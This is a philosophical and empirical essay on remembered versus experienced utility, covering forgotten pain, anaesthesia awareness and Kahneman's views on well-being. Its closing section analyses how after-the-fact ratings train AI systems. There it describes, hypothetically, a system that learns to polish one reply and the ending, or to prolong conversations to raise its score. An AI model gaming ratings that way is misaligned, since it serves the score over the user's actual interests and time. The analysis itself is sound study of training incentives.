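Experiments can show whether people's judgments of a life respond to the things that philosophers say justify them, but not whether a good ending makes a life better, because most people may be wrong about that. *What makes a life meaningful?* reports two studies of ordinary people's judgments that come close to testing the first question. In the second study, how meaningful a life seemed depended on the order of its parts and whether they formed a coherent whole, as well as on the parts themselves. That supports Velleman's description of how people think, but a life can be meaningful without being good for the person who lives it, as some people would say of Jose's life.

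A sharper test would use Velleman's own cases. Researchers could describe two politicians whose fortunes rise by the same amounts at the same ages, one through an election and the other through a lottery, and ask readers to rate each life as a whole and how each man felt at each stage. If readers preferred the elected politician's life but rated both men's feelings the same, neither the slope nor assumed differences in feeling could explain the preference. If they also rated his years as happier, the additive view could explain it.

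## Does pain matter if it will not be remembered?

Readers rated Alex as less happy because of news he never heard. Forgotten pain is the reverse, because the person felt it but afterwards has no memory to judge it by. If only the memory mattered, a drug that erased the memory of an operation would be as good as one that stopped the pain.

### Three patients with the same report

Suppose that three patients have the same hour-long operation with different drugs.

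| What the drugs do | During the operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the pain | Nothing hurts | The patient has no pain to recall |
| Prevent lasting memories | It hurts, and the patient dreads the next minute and may beg the surgeon to stop | The patient recalls nothing |
| Prevent even brief memory | It hurts, but the patient has no sense of the moment before | The patient recalls nothing |

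The next day, all three would say they remember no pain. Their later choices would be no more informative than those of the amnesic man with two toasters.

People also say they have forgotten a pain when they remember that it was terrible but can't bring back the feeling. *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* gives labour pain as the usual example. A mother who knows that labour was agony still has the kind of memory that matters here, which the patients in the table lack.

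### The argument that forgotten pain is as bad

1. Pain is bad for people because of how it feels when they feel it.
2. Forgetting a pain later does not change how it felt.
3. So forgotten pain is as bad in itself as remembered pain.

The words "in itself" matter because a remembered pain can cause more suffering later. If we multiply intensity by minutes, an hour of pain at 6 out of 10 comes to 360 units. If the patient remembers it and is distressed at a level of 2 for five minutes a day over the next 60 days, that adds 600 units. A drug that blocks the memory prevents the later distress but not the original pain, while an anaesthetic prevents both. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still be very glad of amnesia.

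Morphine complicates the claim that pain is bad because of how it feels. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that patients who receive morphine after a pain has begun commonly say that it is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. So the intensity of a pain can't be all that makes it bad. The claim still holds if "how it feels" includes how much the person minds the pain, which a rating of instant utility is supposed to capture.

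A patient who forms no lasting memory of an operation still feels the same pain during it. Lacking even brief memory may change the pain itself, because that loss is present during the operation. Such a patient can't think "this has gone on for an hour" or take comfort that the operation is nearly over. It is hard to say whether that would be better or worse, or whether such a fragmentary state would be pain as we know it. Patients who answer a surgeon's questions do have brief memory, because they have to hold a question in mind long enough to answer it.

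### Does suffering need a place in a remembered life?

On the blog Conscious Entities (2013), a writer who thinks forgotten pain matters describes a friend who disagrees. The friend says that once he has forgotten a pain, his mind is exactly as it would have been without it, so it makes no sense for him to mind now. But he accepts that he would have minded at the time, and this concedes the argument, which is about how bad the pain was, not whether he should be upset today.

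A commenter in the online discussion *Does it matter if you don't remember* points out that the dead remember nothing. If only remembered pain counted, torturing people to death would be no worse than killing them painlessly.

A more moderate view is that pain matters largely, but not only, through its place in a life that the person remembers. Velleman's distinction between being well off at a moment and having a good life gives this view some support, since a forgotten hour may matter little to the story of a life. Yet imagine a man who suffers agony for an hour every night, forgets it every morning, and has days as good as anyone's. If pain mattered largely through memory, he would have only a slight reason to want a cure, which is hard to believe. The moderate view is more convincing as an account of how memory adds to the importance of pain than as a reason to discount the pain itself.

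### Amnesia as a thought experiment

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman asks readers to imagine an operation during which they will be conscious, scream and beg the surgeon to stop. Afterwards, a drug will erase all memory of it. He reports, from informal observation, that most people are remarkably indifferent to this pain. He felt pity for himself as the patient, but no more than for a stranger. He also asks about a holiday after which all the photographs will be destroyed and a potion will erase every memory. His impression was that this greatly reduces the holiday's value to people.

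The holiday answers are easy to reconcile with the argument, because a holiday that nobody remembers gives no pleasure afterwards and so has lower total utility. Indifference to the operation is harder to reconcile with it, because amnesia does not reduce the pain felt during the operation.

But the indifference may come from how the question is framed, since the operation will happen anyway and the drug is presented as good news. On the website AskPhilosophers, a philosopher describes a deal that people can refuse, in which they suffer an hour of extreme agony and then get complete amnesia and $10,000. Anyone reluctant to accept seems to believe that unremembered pain still matters. A clearer test would ask people how much extra they would pay to have an anaesthetic instead of the amnesia drug for the same operation. Someone who didn't care about forgotten pain would pay nothing extra.

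Dennett imagines mixing curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles but does not dull pain, with a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. Patients would lie still, feel everything and never complain. Dennett thinks that most people would reject the mixture even if it were cheaper and safer than general anaesthesia, though he has met some who would accept it.

*Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, by Savulescu, retells another case with an amnesia drug, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a patient wakes up in hospital not knowing whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in agony, and has forgotten it, or will have a one-hour operation, also in agony, later today. Most people in his place would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation, although that means ten times as much pain.

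This preference is a bias towards the future and has little to do with forgetting. Parfit needs the amnesia only because the patient would otherwise know which operation was his. Someone who clearly remembered yesterday's ten hours would probably still rather have them in the past than face one hour to come. The bias may explain why a forgotten pain seems unimportant to someone looking back, as the blogger's friend was. It can't explain the indifference Kahneman observed, because the operation in his example still lay ahead.

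*Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* (2014) distinguishes whether pain is less bad for people who will not remember it from whether they have less reason to fear it. The answers can differ because part of what people fear about an operation is the aftermath, such as nightmares, and amnesia gives them good reason to fear that less.

### Sedation that blocks memory

Midazolam, a common sedative, calms patients and stops them from forming lasting memories while it is working. It does little for pain, so doctors often give a painkiller with it. In *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, Salis and Brenna (2022) observe that conscious sedation can produce amnesia without fully relieving pain. They think this reflects a widespread but rarely stated belief among doctors that pain is brief and the lasting harm comes from remembering it.

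Sedated patients can usually say whether they are in pain. In the colonoscopy trial, nearly nine in ten patients had the sedative midazolam, yet the average peak pain rating among all patients was about 8 out of 10.

Light sedation can still be reasonable because deeper sedation carries more risk to breathing. But if the argument about forgotten pain is right, the lower risk comes with real pain, and the patient should know that. In Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture*, an essayist who remembers such an episode argues that doctors should put the question to patients and let them judge it by their own philosophy. Telling them is also easier than in the case Armitage considers, because knowing about midazolam is unlikely to stop it from working.

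Doctors have not always been open about using drugs that disrupt memory. Dennett describes "twilight sleep", a once-popular treatment for childbirth that combined scopolamine, which disrupts memory, with morphine or a sedative. He also quotes an anaesthetist who said that colleagues sometimes gave scopolamine when they suspected that a patient had been awake in surgery, "to get us off the hook".

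### Responses under general anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is supposed to prevent the experience of surgery as well as the memory of it. Researchers check this with the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles, they inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of it, so the patient can still move that hand. They then ask the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze twice if in pain.

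*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports one such study in ordinary practice, and the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports a larger one in younger patients. Both studies tested patients just after doctors had put breathing tubes into their windpipes.

| Study | Patients | Responded to a command | Responders who signalled pain | Later recall |
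|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 260 adults | 12 (4.6%) | 5 of 12 | None among the 253 people asked |
| 2022 | 338 people aged 18 to 40 | 37 (11%) | About half | Nobody recalled the commands, and one person recalled the surgery |

About 2% of the patients in the earlier study and 5% in the later one signalled pain, and almost none of them could have reported it the next day. In the 2022 study, fewer patients responded when doctors gave the anaesthetic continuously until the tube was in, so some of this pain is preventable.

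*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites a much higher figure from a meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. That is probably higher than the rate in routine surgery, because studies of this kind often deliberately kept the anaesthetic low (Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb, 2026, *Making brain monitoring routine*).

The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit doubts that the squeezes are signs of consciousness. In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025), he notes that patients with a free hand rarely move it unless told to, whereas people in agony would probably move it unprompted. By contrast, patients who have had no paralysing drug move when the surgeon cuts but never on command. Pandit suggests that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain.

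His observation about the free hand is a good reason to think that few responders are in severe pain. The method is also somewhat noisy. In the 2022 study, researchers read out a nonsense statement as a check, and four patients squeezed after the nonsense but not after the command, compared with 13 who did the reverse. Still, squeezing twice to report pain is hard to do without understanding the question.

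Pandit also points out that these patients have little recall and no later trauma. Berger-Estilita and colleagues write that responding without recall "does not clearly map onto patient-centered harm". This is fair if harm means later suffering, but it leaves open whether patients suffered at the time. Pandit's own figures suggest that trauma is a poor guide to pain. In the largest British audit, patients who remembered being awake found the paralysis more distressing than any pain, and only those who had received paralysing drugs were traumatised.

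### How could anyone know?

*Inverse p-zombies* quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that most people say one feels nothing under anaesthetic, but some say that one might feel and forget it completely. Asking patients afterwards can't show which view is right. Even the reported rate of remembered awareness depends on how patients are asked. According to *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, about 1 patient in 19,600 reports awareness unprompted, but interviews find about 1 in 1,000.

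Dennett answered by looking at what the drugs do. General anaesthetics suppress the part of the brainstem that keeps the cortex aroused, and his imaginary mixture would leave it working. Later research supports treating memory loss as a separate effect. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, another 2026 review, describes mice that lacked one kind of receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as it sedated other mice but did not impair their memory. An anaesthetic can therefore cause amnesia and sleep by different routes, so a blank memory is weak evidence that the patient was unconscious.

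Studies can also shorten the time available for forgetting. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers sedated healthy men until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them at once. Most had been having some kind of experience, generated by their own minds and often without awareness of their surroundings. People who don't respond may therefore still be conscious. But these men were not having surgery, so the experiments don't show how often surgical patients feel pain.

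### Infants, and effects without recollection

In the 1940s, some doctors mistook curare for an anaesthetic and operated on patients who were fully awake and could not move. When the drug wore off, the patients complained that they had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them until a colleague took curare in a careful test and confirmed it. Dennett suggests that the disbelief may have lasted because most of the patients were infants and small children.

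Babies can't squeeze a hand on request, so researchers rely on bodily signs of pain. In 1987, K. J. S. Anand and colleagues published a trial of 16 premature babies having heart surgery. All received nitrous oxide and curare, and half also received the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. Stress hormones don't prove that the babies felt pain, and neither does movement, since even brain-dead patients can move in response to injury. But doctors have good reason to assume pain when a baby has an active brain and reacts in the same ways as an adult who reports pain.

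Early pain can also have effects that don't depend on recollection. Anna Taddio, Joel Katz and colleagues reported in 1997 that boys circumcised as newborns without pain relief reacted more strongly to a vaccination at four to six months than uncircumcised boys did. Boys circumcised with an anaesthetic cream fell in between. The boys presumably didn't remember the operation. In adults, such effects are harder to interpret. *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* pools studies of whether events under anaesthesia influence people who can't recall them, but any such influence could come from processing that was never conscious.

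These effects are a further reason to treat pain in infants, and perhaps a strong one for a healthy baby, but they can't be the only reason. If pain mattered only because of its lasting effects, a newborn who was going to die within days would have no claim to pain relief.

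## Whose assessment should count: the person living it or the person looking back

A dying newborn has a claim to pain relief even though the baby will never look back on the pain. Adults' later judgment of an experience can contradict what they reported at the time. When it does, some people think the reports should count, and others the later judgment. Kahneman came to think that both matter, and some philosophers think that neither settles how good an experience was for the person who had it.

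### The case for the moments

1. Pleasure is good for people, and pain is bad for them, when they feel it.
2. The pleasure and pain in an episode are the pleasure and pain of its moments.
3. Memory keeps only a few of those moments and hardly any record of how many there were.
4. So when a later judgment conflicts with reports made at the time, the reports are the better guide to how much pleasure and pain the episode contained.

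Kahneman and Riis support this view with two imaginary countries. People in one say they are dissatisfied with their lives but are consistently cheerful. People in the other say they are satisfied but are usually sad or angry. Kahneman and Riis expect most people to trust the feelings over the stated satisfaction when judging which country is better off.

Kahneman and Riis suspect that France and the United States are a mild version of this case. The French report life satisfaction about half a standard deviation lower than Americans do, roughly the gap between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis find it hard to believe that the average employed French person feels that bad. The French also rate their health much worse than Americans do, yet they live three years longer. Across 18 rich Western countries, average self-rated health had no relation to life expectancy (a correlation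 of −0.03). If national habits of speech can lower health ratings, they may lower life ratings too. This evidence is only suggestive, since people can live long and feel ill, and Kahneman and Riis had only proposed a study of moment-to-moment feelings in the two countries.

The same reasoning applies to policy, where Kahneman and Sugden explored replacing stated preferences with reports of feelings. They thought people mispredict their feelings because they underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. In health care, economists often count a year of illness as a fraction of a healthy year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman objected that healthy people set these fractions, which therefore reflect how much they fear the illness.

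The argument's conclusion is about how much pleasure and pain an episode contained. To conclude that the reports also show how good the episode was for the person, one must assume that nothing but pleasure and pain matters. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin declined to assert this in 1997.

### The case for looking back

1. What is good for people depends largely on what they want for themselves on reflection.
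2. In the long run, people want a life that they can look back on with satisfaction more than they want the largest sum of pleasant moments.
3. So people's judgments of their own past have an authority that reports of their feelings cannot override.

Kahneman said in a Conversations with Tyler interview (2018) that he had left research on happiness partly because people seem to want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives rather than to maximise pleasant experience. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, about 60% chose high life satisfaction over feeling happy from day to day. Students at a competitive university may care unusually much about achievement, yet about 40% of them still chose day-to-day happiness.

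In 2010 the economist Andreas Knabe and his co-authors found that unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs. They enjoyed each activity less, but they didn't spend hours at work, which people tend not to enjoy much. But unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and many are desperate to find work. A government that looked only at how people feel on average over a day would conclude that losing a job does them little harm.

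People looking back may also know things that nobody knew at the time. In the same interview, Kahneman noted that endings are especially important when people pursue a goal, because success or failure affects how they see the whole effort. A student who revises for months doesn't know while revising whether the work will pay off, and can take the result into account only when looking back.

Two other arguments for this view are weaker. One is that memories are, as Kahneman put it in 2018, "the only thing we get to keep". But keeping a memory means being able to recall it, and each recollection also passes, so if moments don't count because they are gone, recollections don't count either.

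The other argument for the person looking back is that people choose by what they remember. Kahneman (2010), in *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, gives the example of a patient who has had colonoscopies from two surgeons and picks the one who left the less unpleasant memory. He adds that people usually think even of the future as anticipated memories. These claims may be true, but they don't show that people should choose this way, and Kahneman himself called the pattern a tyranny.

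Satisfaction may also reflect standards that people have absorbed from others. In the study of working women in Texas, income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but at only 0.05 with enjoyment during the day. Divorced women reported slightly lower life satisfaction than married women but slightly better moods. The women may have judged their lives by what mattered most to them, or by a conventional idea of success that had little bearing on how they felt.

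### How Kahneman changed his mind

In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues compared evaluating the past with speaking grammatically or reasoning deductively. People do all three routinely, and all three have rules for identifying errors. Kahneman took the same view in his 1999 essay on objective happiness, writing that the way people evaluate past episodes can produce "absurd preferences".

In 1999 Kahneman argued that people's judgments of their lives are only flawed indicators of how they felt. By 2005 he had withdrawn this claim in a paper with Riis, which proposed a "hybrid" concept of well-being that includes both a person's feelings over a period and their overall judgment of life during it. The two are related but not the same. In a sample of Texas women, overall judgments and feelings on a particular day correlated at 0.38.

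Kahneman and Riis also expected people's feelings and their judgments about their lives to have different effects. Bad feelings may damage health by causing stress, whereas a judgment about how life is going may lead someone to get divorced or see a therapist. They had no data to test this expectation, but presented it as a reason to measure both.

Kahneman's position shifted unevenly. In the 2010 talk he still sided mostly with experience, saying that people take holidays largely for the sake of their memories and that this is hard to justify. A year later, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he defended the hybrid view to a general audience, arguing that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want, and that it must consider how people feel while living their lives as well as what they think about them.

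In 2022 Kahneman said that he had given up on happiness as the whole solution but had not replaced it with life satisfaction, which people judge by looking back. He had found that his theory of well-being didn't match what people wanted for themselves, didn't know how to solve the problem, and moved on to other work.

His difficulty was that the hybrid view requires researchers to measure two things but includes no rule for when the two disagree. Kahneman and Riis left the general question open and answered it for particular cases. In comparing France with the United States, they would trust feelings. In the politics of a single country, they thought that dissatisfaction could matter much more, because dissatisfied people who agree on a cause and a remedy start social movements. These consequences give a government a good reason to pay attention to dissatisfaction, but they don't show that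 dissatisfaction is part of how well somebody's life is going.

### Informed preferences and other goods

Feelings and memories could both be evidence about something else, such as what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The man with amnesia would want the toaster that doesn't shock him. The cold-water students would presumably want the short trial, since people who see two such options described side by side almost always choose the shorter one. A climber who knows exactly how cold and frightening an expedition will be can still want to go, so on this view the expedition may be good for the climber even if most of its moments are unpleasant.

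Real choices are often badly informed, and in 1997 Kahneman and colleagues asked whether preferences that almost completely ignore duration deserve respect. They didn't think this question supported paternalism. People value freedom, and those with the power to coerce others may abuse that power. These are better reasons for leaving people alone than the assumption that everyone knows what is good for them. A doctor can therefore believe that a patient is choosing the worse option and still have to respect the choice.

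Other philosophers think some things are good for people even if those things don't feel good and nobody wants them. A painter might work for decades in poverty, sell nothing and die believing the work was worthless, although the paintings are masterpieces. Such a painter feels bad most of the time and looks back on the life unfavorably. Someone could still think this a better life than a comfortable one in which the same person never painted. If they are right, both the painter's moment-to-moment experience and the painter's final judgment leave out the achievement.

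Kahneman and Riis tried to accommodate such views by noting that every theory of well-being ranks some activities and states of mind above others. Whether the better state is pleasure, absorption in a task or a spiritual pursuit, people do better by spending more time in it. This accounts for the painter's hours of concentration but not for the quality of the paintings, which doesn't depend on how the hours felt. But it is difficult to say which goods of this second kind should count, and why they are good for somebody who neither enjoys nor wants them.

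### Recollection as a later pleasure or pain

There is another way to defend choosing the longer cold-water trial. Jon Elster and George Loewenstein argued in a 1992 chapter, "Utility from Memory and Anticipation", that people get pleasure and pain from remembering and looking forward as well as from the present. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* models feelings before, during and after an event and adds them up. If the long trial leaves a less unpleasant memory, the students might avoid enough discomfort later to make up for the extra 30 seconds of pain.

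This defence assumes that only moments count, though it is often taken as support for the person looking back. Kahneman and Riis reason this way about graduating from college. They give the hour of the ceremony no special weight in itself, but hold that it matters more than other hours because people look forward to it for years and often recall it afterwards.

The cold-water experiment allows a rough calculation. For the 21 students who felt relief, discomfort fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on the 14-point scale during the last 30 seconds. If it fell steadily, it averaged 6.45, and the extra time added about 194 point-seconds of discomfort. But the extra time also lowered the peak-end average by 2.05 points, from 8.5 to 6.45. The calculation assumes that people who recall a trial feel some share of the remembered discomfort again, and that they would spend the same amount of time recalling either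 trial.

| Share of the remembered discomfort felt again | Discomfort saved per second of recollection | Recollection needed to make up for the extra 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.05 | About a minute and a half |
| 10% | 0.205 | About 16 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0205 | About 2.6 hours |

Remembering cold water probably hurts far less than being in it. Even if the memory hurt 10% as much, a student would have to think about the tub for ten seconds at a time, more than 90 times. Few people would think about a mild laboratory experiment that often.

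The same calculation favours the gentler ending more in the colonoscopy trial. The ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point out of 10 and added perhaps 1 or 2 units of pain (intensity times minutes). If patients feel a tenth of the remembered discomfort while recalling the examination, 20 to 40 minutes of recollection would make up for the extra pain. A nervous patient might well spend that long thinking about the examination in the years before the next one.

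If a better memory did make up for a student's extra discomfort, that was luck. It doesn't explain what the student did, because Kahneman and colleagues denied that the students were willing to suffer for the sake of a better memory.

The sums may also overstate the value of the longer trial. Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, argue that a happy memory is a pleasure in itself but also raises the standard by which people judge the present, so a splendid holiday can make next year's ordinary one disappointing. A painful memory has the opposite effects. A student who remembers the cold water as worse may find it more unpleasant to recall but may enjoy a warm bath more. This second effect would partly cancel the benefit of the milder ending.

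Kahneman doubted that people spend enough time remembering for it to matter much. In the 2010 talk he described three weeks in Antarctica as the best holiday of his life. He estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes recalling it in the following four years, and that looking through his photographs would have added an hour. Three weeks contain roughly 336 waking hours, so even with the photographs he would have spent less than half a per cent as long remembering the trip as he spent on it. In 2018 he acknowledged that he rarely went back to his memories on purpose and had little empathy for the idea of reliving a holiday. The figure would be larger for people who enjoy reminiscing.

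### A report or a verdict?

These views disagree most deeply about what people do when they look back on an experience. They may be reporting how it felt, which they can get wrong, or judging whether it was worth having, in which case it is less clear that anything could prove them wrong.

Many of the cold-water students' answers were reports. On average, the students said that the long trial had been less cold at its coldest, which was false. A marathon runner who says a week later that the race was worth it is instead giving a verdict. A record showing that most of the miles hurt would not prove the runner wrong, and the runner may already know that they did.

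People's verdicts on an experience usually depend on what they remember of it. If the runner thinks the race was worthwhile partly because it hurt for only the last half hour, and the record shows three hours of pain, the runner might reach a different verdict. A reasonable test is therefore to show people the full record, including how long everything lasted, and ask them again. If they change their minds, their first answer rested on a mistake. If they don't, the only people who can still call the answer wrong are those who think that only how the moments felt matters, or that some other good outweighs the person's own opinion.

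The cold-water paper ends with such a conflict, over whether a doctor should prolong a medical procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it beforehand. But the experiment suggests that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one, and people normally trust experience more than a description. Kahneman and colleagues asked which preference the doctor should treat as authoritative, and thought there might be no simple answer.

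Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treated the doctor's problem as a moral question. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, although they may upset some of our unreflective assumptions about pain. Perrett's conclusion is easiest to accept if the patients are reporting how much pain they felt, because the doctor then has more reason to spare them pain than to act on their mistake. If they are giving a verdict on the experience, the dilemma is real.

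Neither group of patients has all the relevant information. Those who only hear a description have not felt the milder ending, and those who have felt both endings may not know how long each one took. The best people to ask would be patients who have had both versions and can see the times and pain ratings for each. If most of them still preferred the longer version, it would be hard to keep calling that preference a mistake.

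Some conflicts would remain after this test, because nobody assesses an experience from a neutral position. People looking back no longer have to bear the pain, so they can easily say it was worth it. People in the middle of it may want to stop even if that means giving up something they have wanted for years. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to how the moments felt when an episode serves no further purpose, as with a hand in cold water, and to the later verdict when somebody has chosen a long project for its result.

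### A screening test and a holiday

These views lead to different advice in ordinary decisions. For example, a doctor can end a painful screening test immediately or leave the instrument still for another, milder minute. A traveller with two free weeks can take a long, mild holiday or a short, vivid one followed by ten days at home.

Kahneman used a simpler version of the holiday example in 2010. If the second week of a holiday is just as good as the first, a two-week holiday contains twice as much pleasure as a one-week holiday, but it is hardly any better in memory because the second week adds nothing new to the story.

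Suppose the mild holiday scores a steady 3 for 14 days. The vivid one lasts 4 days and averages 6, with a best moment of 9 and a last moment of 8. Days at home score 1.

| | Total over the 14 days | Peak-end average of the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Long and mild | 14 × 3 = 42 | 3 |
| Short and vivid, then home | (4 × 6) + (10 × 1) = 34 | 8.5 |

| View | Screening test | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Only the moments count | End at once, unless the extra minute prevents more suffering later | Long and mild |
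| The later judgment counts | Add the milder minute | Short and vivid |
| Both count | Reduce the worst pain first, then weigh the extra minute against the better memory | Depends on the weights |
| Informed preference counts | Describe both endings and let the patient choose | Whichever the traveller would choose knowing how each would feel and what memories it would leave |
| Other goods count too | Put the patient's health first, and be honest about the extra minute | Consider also what the traveller will learn or achieve, and with whom |

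All these views favour having the test if it is likely to catch a cancer early, since the years of life it saves contain pleasant moments, satisfaction and most other goods. They also favour better pain relief at the worst point, if it is safe. Whether to add the extra minute is an issue only when doctors can't reduce the pain any further.

The hybrid view can't rank the two holidays until somebody sets the weights. Over the two weeks, the long holiday averages 3.0 per day and the short one 2.4, a difference of 0.6, but the short holiday's peak-end average is 5.5 higher. The short holiday comes out ahead if the later judgment gets more than about a tenth of the weight. The hybrid view gives no reason to set the weight above or below a tenth.

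For someone who counts only pleasure felt in the moment, remembering the short holiday is unlikely to make up for its lower total. The long holiday's total is higher by 8 points times days, or 128 points times waking hours. If the traveller feels a tenth of the remembered pleasure when thinking of either trip, thinking of the short one is better by 0.55 points. Making up the difference would then take about 233 hours of reminiscing, or 27 years at ten minutes a week.

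The days at home make a much bigger difference. If they score 2 instead of 1, the short holiday's total rises from 34 to 44 and it comes out ahead. Two travellers with the same scores for each holiday could therefore have good reason to choose differently, even if both counted only moments, because one has a more pleasant life at home.

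## After-the-fact ratings as a training signal for AI systems

Companies train AI systems partly on people's judgments. Some of those judgments are made after an experience has ended, such as a long conversation, which makes them remembered utilities, like a traveller's rating of a holiday. Training pushes a system towards whatever raises the ratings, so if raters give little weight to the middle of a conversation or to its length, training does little to improve either.

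### How judgments become training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company uses ratings to train ChatGPT. Developers give a language model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. People can't rate every response, so the ratings often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on a sample of people's judgments to predict their ratings.

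| What people judge | Example | Room for peak-end effects |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Choosing the better of two answers to the same question | Little, because the rater can reread both |
| A whole conversation | An end-of-interaction rating, such as one score from 1 to 5 for a session | Yes |
| Recorded behaviour | Labelling a clip of a simulated robot "bad", "neutral" or "good" | Yes |

Someone who rates a conversation or a clip has to compress many moments into one score, as viewers did in the film-clip experiments. Such scores are also sparse. In *MemUse* (2026), 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion over several months and rated each session from 1 to 7. The 1,872 sessions contained 21,575 turns, or about 11.5 turns per score. The researchers excluded nine people from the analysis because they gave nearly the same rating every time.

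### Do later turns count more?

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked paid online workers to talk to one of four chatbots, which replied six times. After each reply, the workers marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, which produced about 68 final ratings per chatbot. The researchers calculated how strongly each turn's marks predicted the final rating. Later turns generally counted more, whereas all six would have counted about equally if the workers had averaged them. Smith and colleagues call this a possible recency bias.

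The later turns may have counted more simply because they were better evidence of a chatbot's quality. Conversations open with greetings, which reveal little, and repetition and contradiction take several turns to appear. When other workers chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn, the strongest chatbot had little or no advantage in the first turn or two and did better later.

Giving the ending extra weight is easier to justify when a conversation has a purpose, because a person who gets what they wanted has good reason to be satisfied, however the conversation began. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had workers read 40 conversations in which one person, standing in for an AI system, recommended films to another. Whether the recommender succeeded in the final turn affected the overall rating more than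 the earlier turns did. About 11% of the workers' comments mentioned this, including one that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern. It collected 1,131 conversations in which people put their own questions to a search assistant played by another person. Predictions of overall satisfaction improved slightly when the early turns got more weight. Given two conversations by the same user, one satisfying and one not, the plain average of the user's turn ratings identified the satisfying one 86.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for an average weighted by position. The users had rated each turn just before rating the whole conversation, which may have encouraged them to average their turn ratings.

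Both results make sense if people give the most weight to the turn that settles the task. Someone looking for a film succeeds when they accept a suggestion, usually late in the conversation, while someone searching for information often asks the main question first and the follow-ups later. Neither study tested this explanation. A test would need conversations in which the task succeeds early and small talk of varying quality follows. If the quality of the small talk still affected the overall rating, people would be giving the ending weight that task success can't explain.

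The evidence on peaks is thinner. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and language models. The workers rated the empathy of individual replies and of whole conversations. Conversations with even one poor reply had much lower overall ratings. The workers may have given extra weight to the worst moment, but a poor reply also lowers the plain average, and those conversations may have been worse in other ways. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting ratings for each turn because a few key turns may dominate the experience and a score for the whole conversation can't show which ones. They did not measure how much the key turns count.

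### Two conversations of ten turns

Suppose a user rates every reply from 0 to 10 as it arrives, with 5 as neutral. In a steady conversation, all ten replies score 7. In an uneven one, eight replies score 4, the ninth scores 10 and the last scores 9. A padded version of the uneven conversation has ten more replies at 4 before the final two.

| Conversation | Sum | Sum measured from neutral | Mean | Peak-end average |
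|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 10 turns | 70 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Uneven, 10 turns | 51 | 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| Uneven and padded, 20 turns | 91 | −9 | 4.55 | 9.5 |

Training on the sum or mean of the reply scores in the ten-turn conversations will push a system towards the steady conversation. Training on the peak-end average will push it towards the uneven one, although most of the replies in it are worse than neutral. Raising one of the dull replies from 4 to 7 adds 3 to the sum and 0.3 to the mean but nothing to the peak-end average. Raising the last reply from 9 to 10 adds only 1 to the sum and 0.1 to the mean, but 0.5 to the peak-end average. A system trained on the peak-end average would therefore learn to produce one excellent reply and a good ending, and would gain nothing by improving the rest.

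A glaring failure does lower the peak-end average sharply. If one early reply in the steady conversation scored 0, it would be the most intense moment, and the peak-end average would fall from 7 to 3.5, while the mean would fall only to 6.3. Training on such ratings could therefore teach a system to avoid such failures.

Of the scores in the table, only the sum measured from neutral handles length sensibly. The padding adds ten dull turns but leaves the peak-end average at 9.5. The mean falls, but only because the extra replies are below average; twenty replies at 7 would have the same mean as ten. The raw sum rises with every added reply that scores above 0, so training on it would teach the system to keep people talking. The result depends on where zero is set, as it did with the hour's queue at the theme park. Even the sum measured from neutral rewards extra replies that are mildly pleasant,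 unless the user's rating accounts for what else they could have done with the time.

Real raters seem fairly tolerant of wasted time. In a study by Siro and colleagues, workers judged a conversation inefficient if the system made no suitable suggestion within its first three exchanges, and 64% of the inefficient conversations still got a satisfactory overall rating. The workers only read the conversations, so they lost none of the time. Efficiency correlated with the overall rating at 0.57, the weakest correlation among the four aspects of the whole conversation that they judged. Part of that correlation probably reflects success, since a system that had failed in the first three exchanges was less likely to succeed later.

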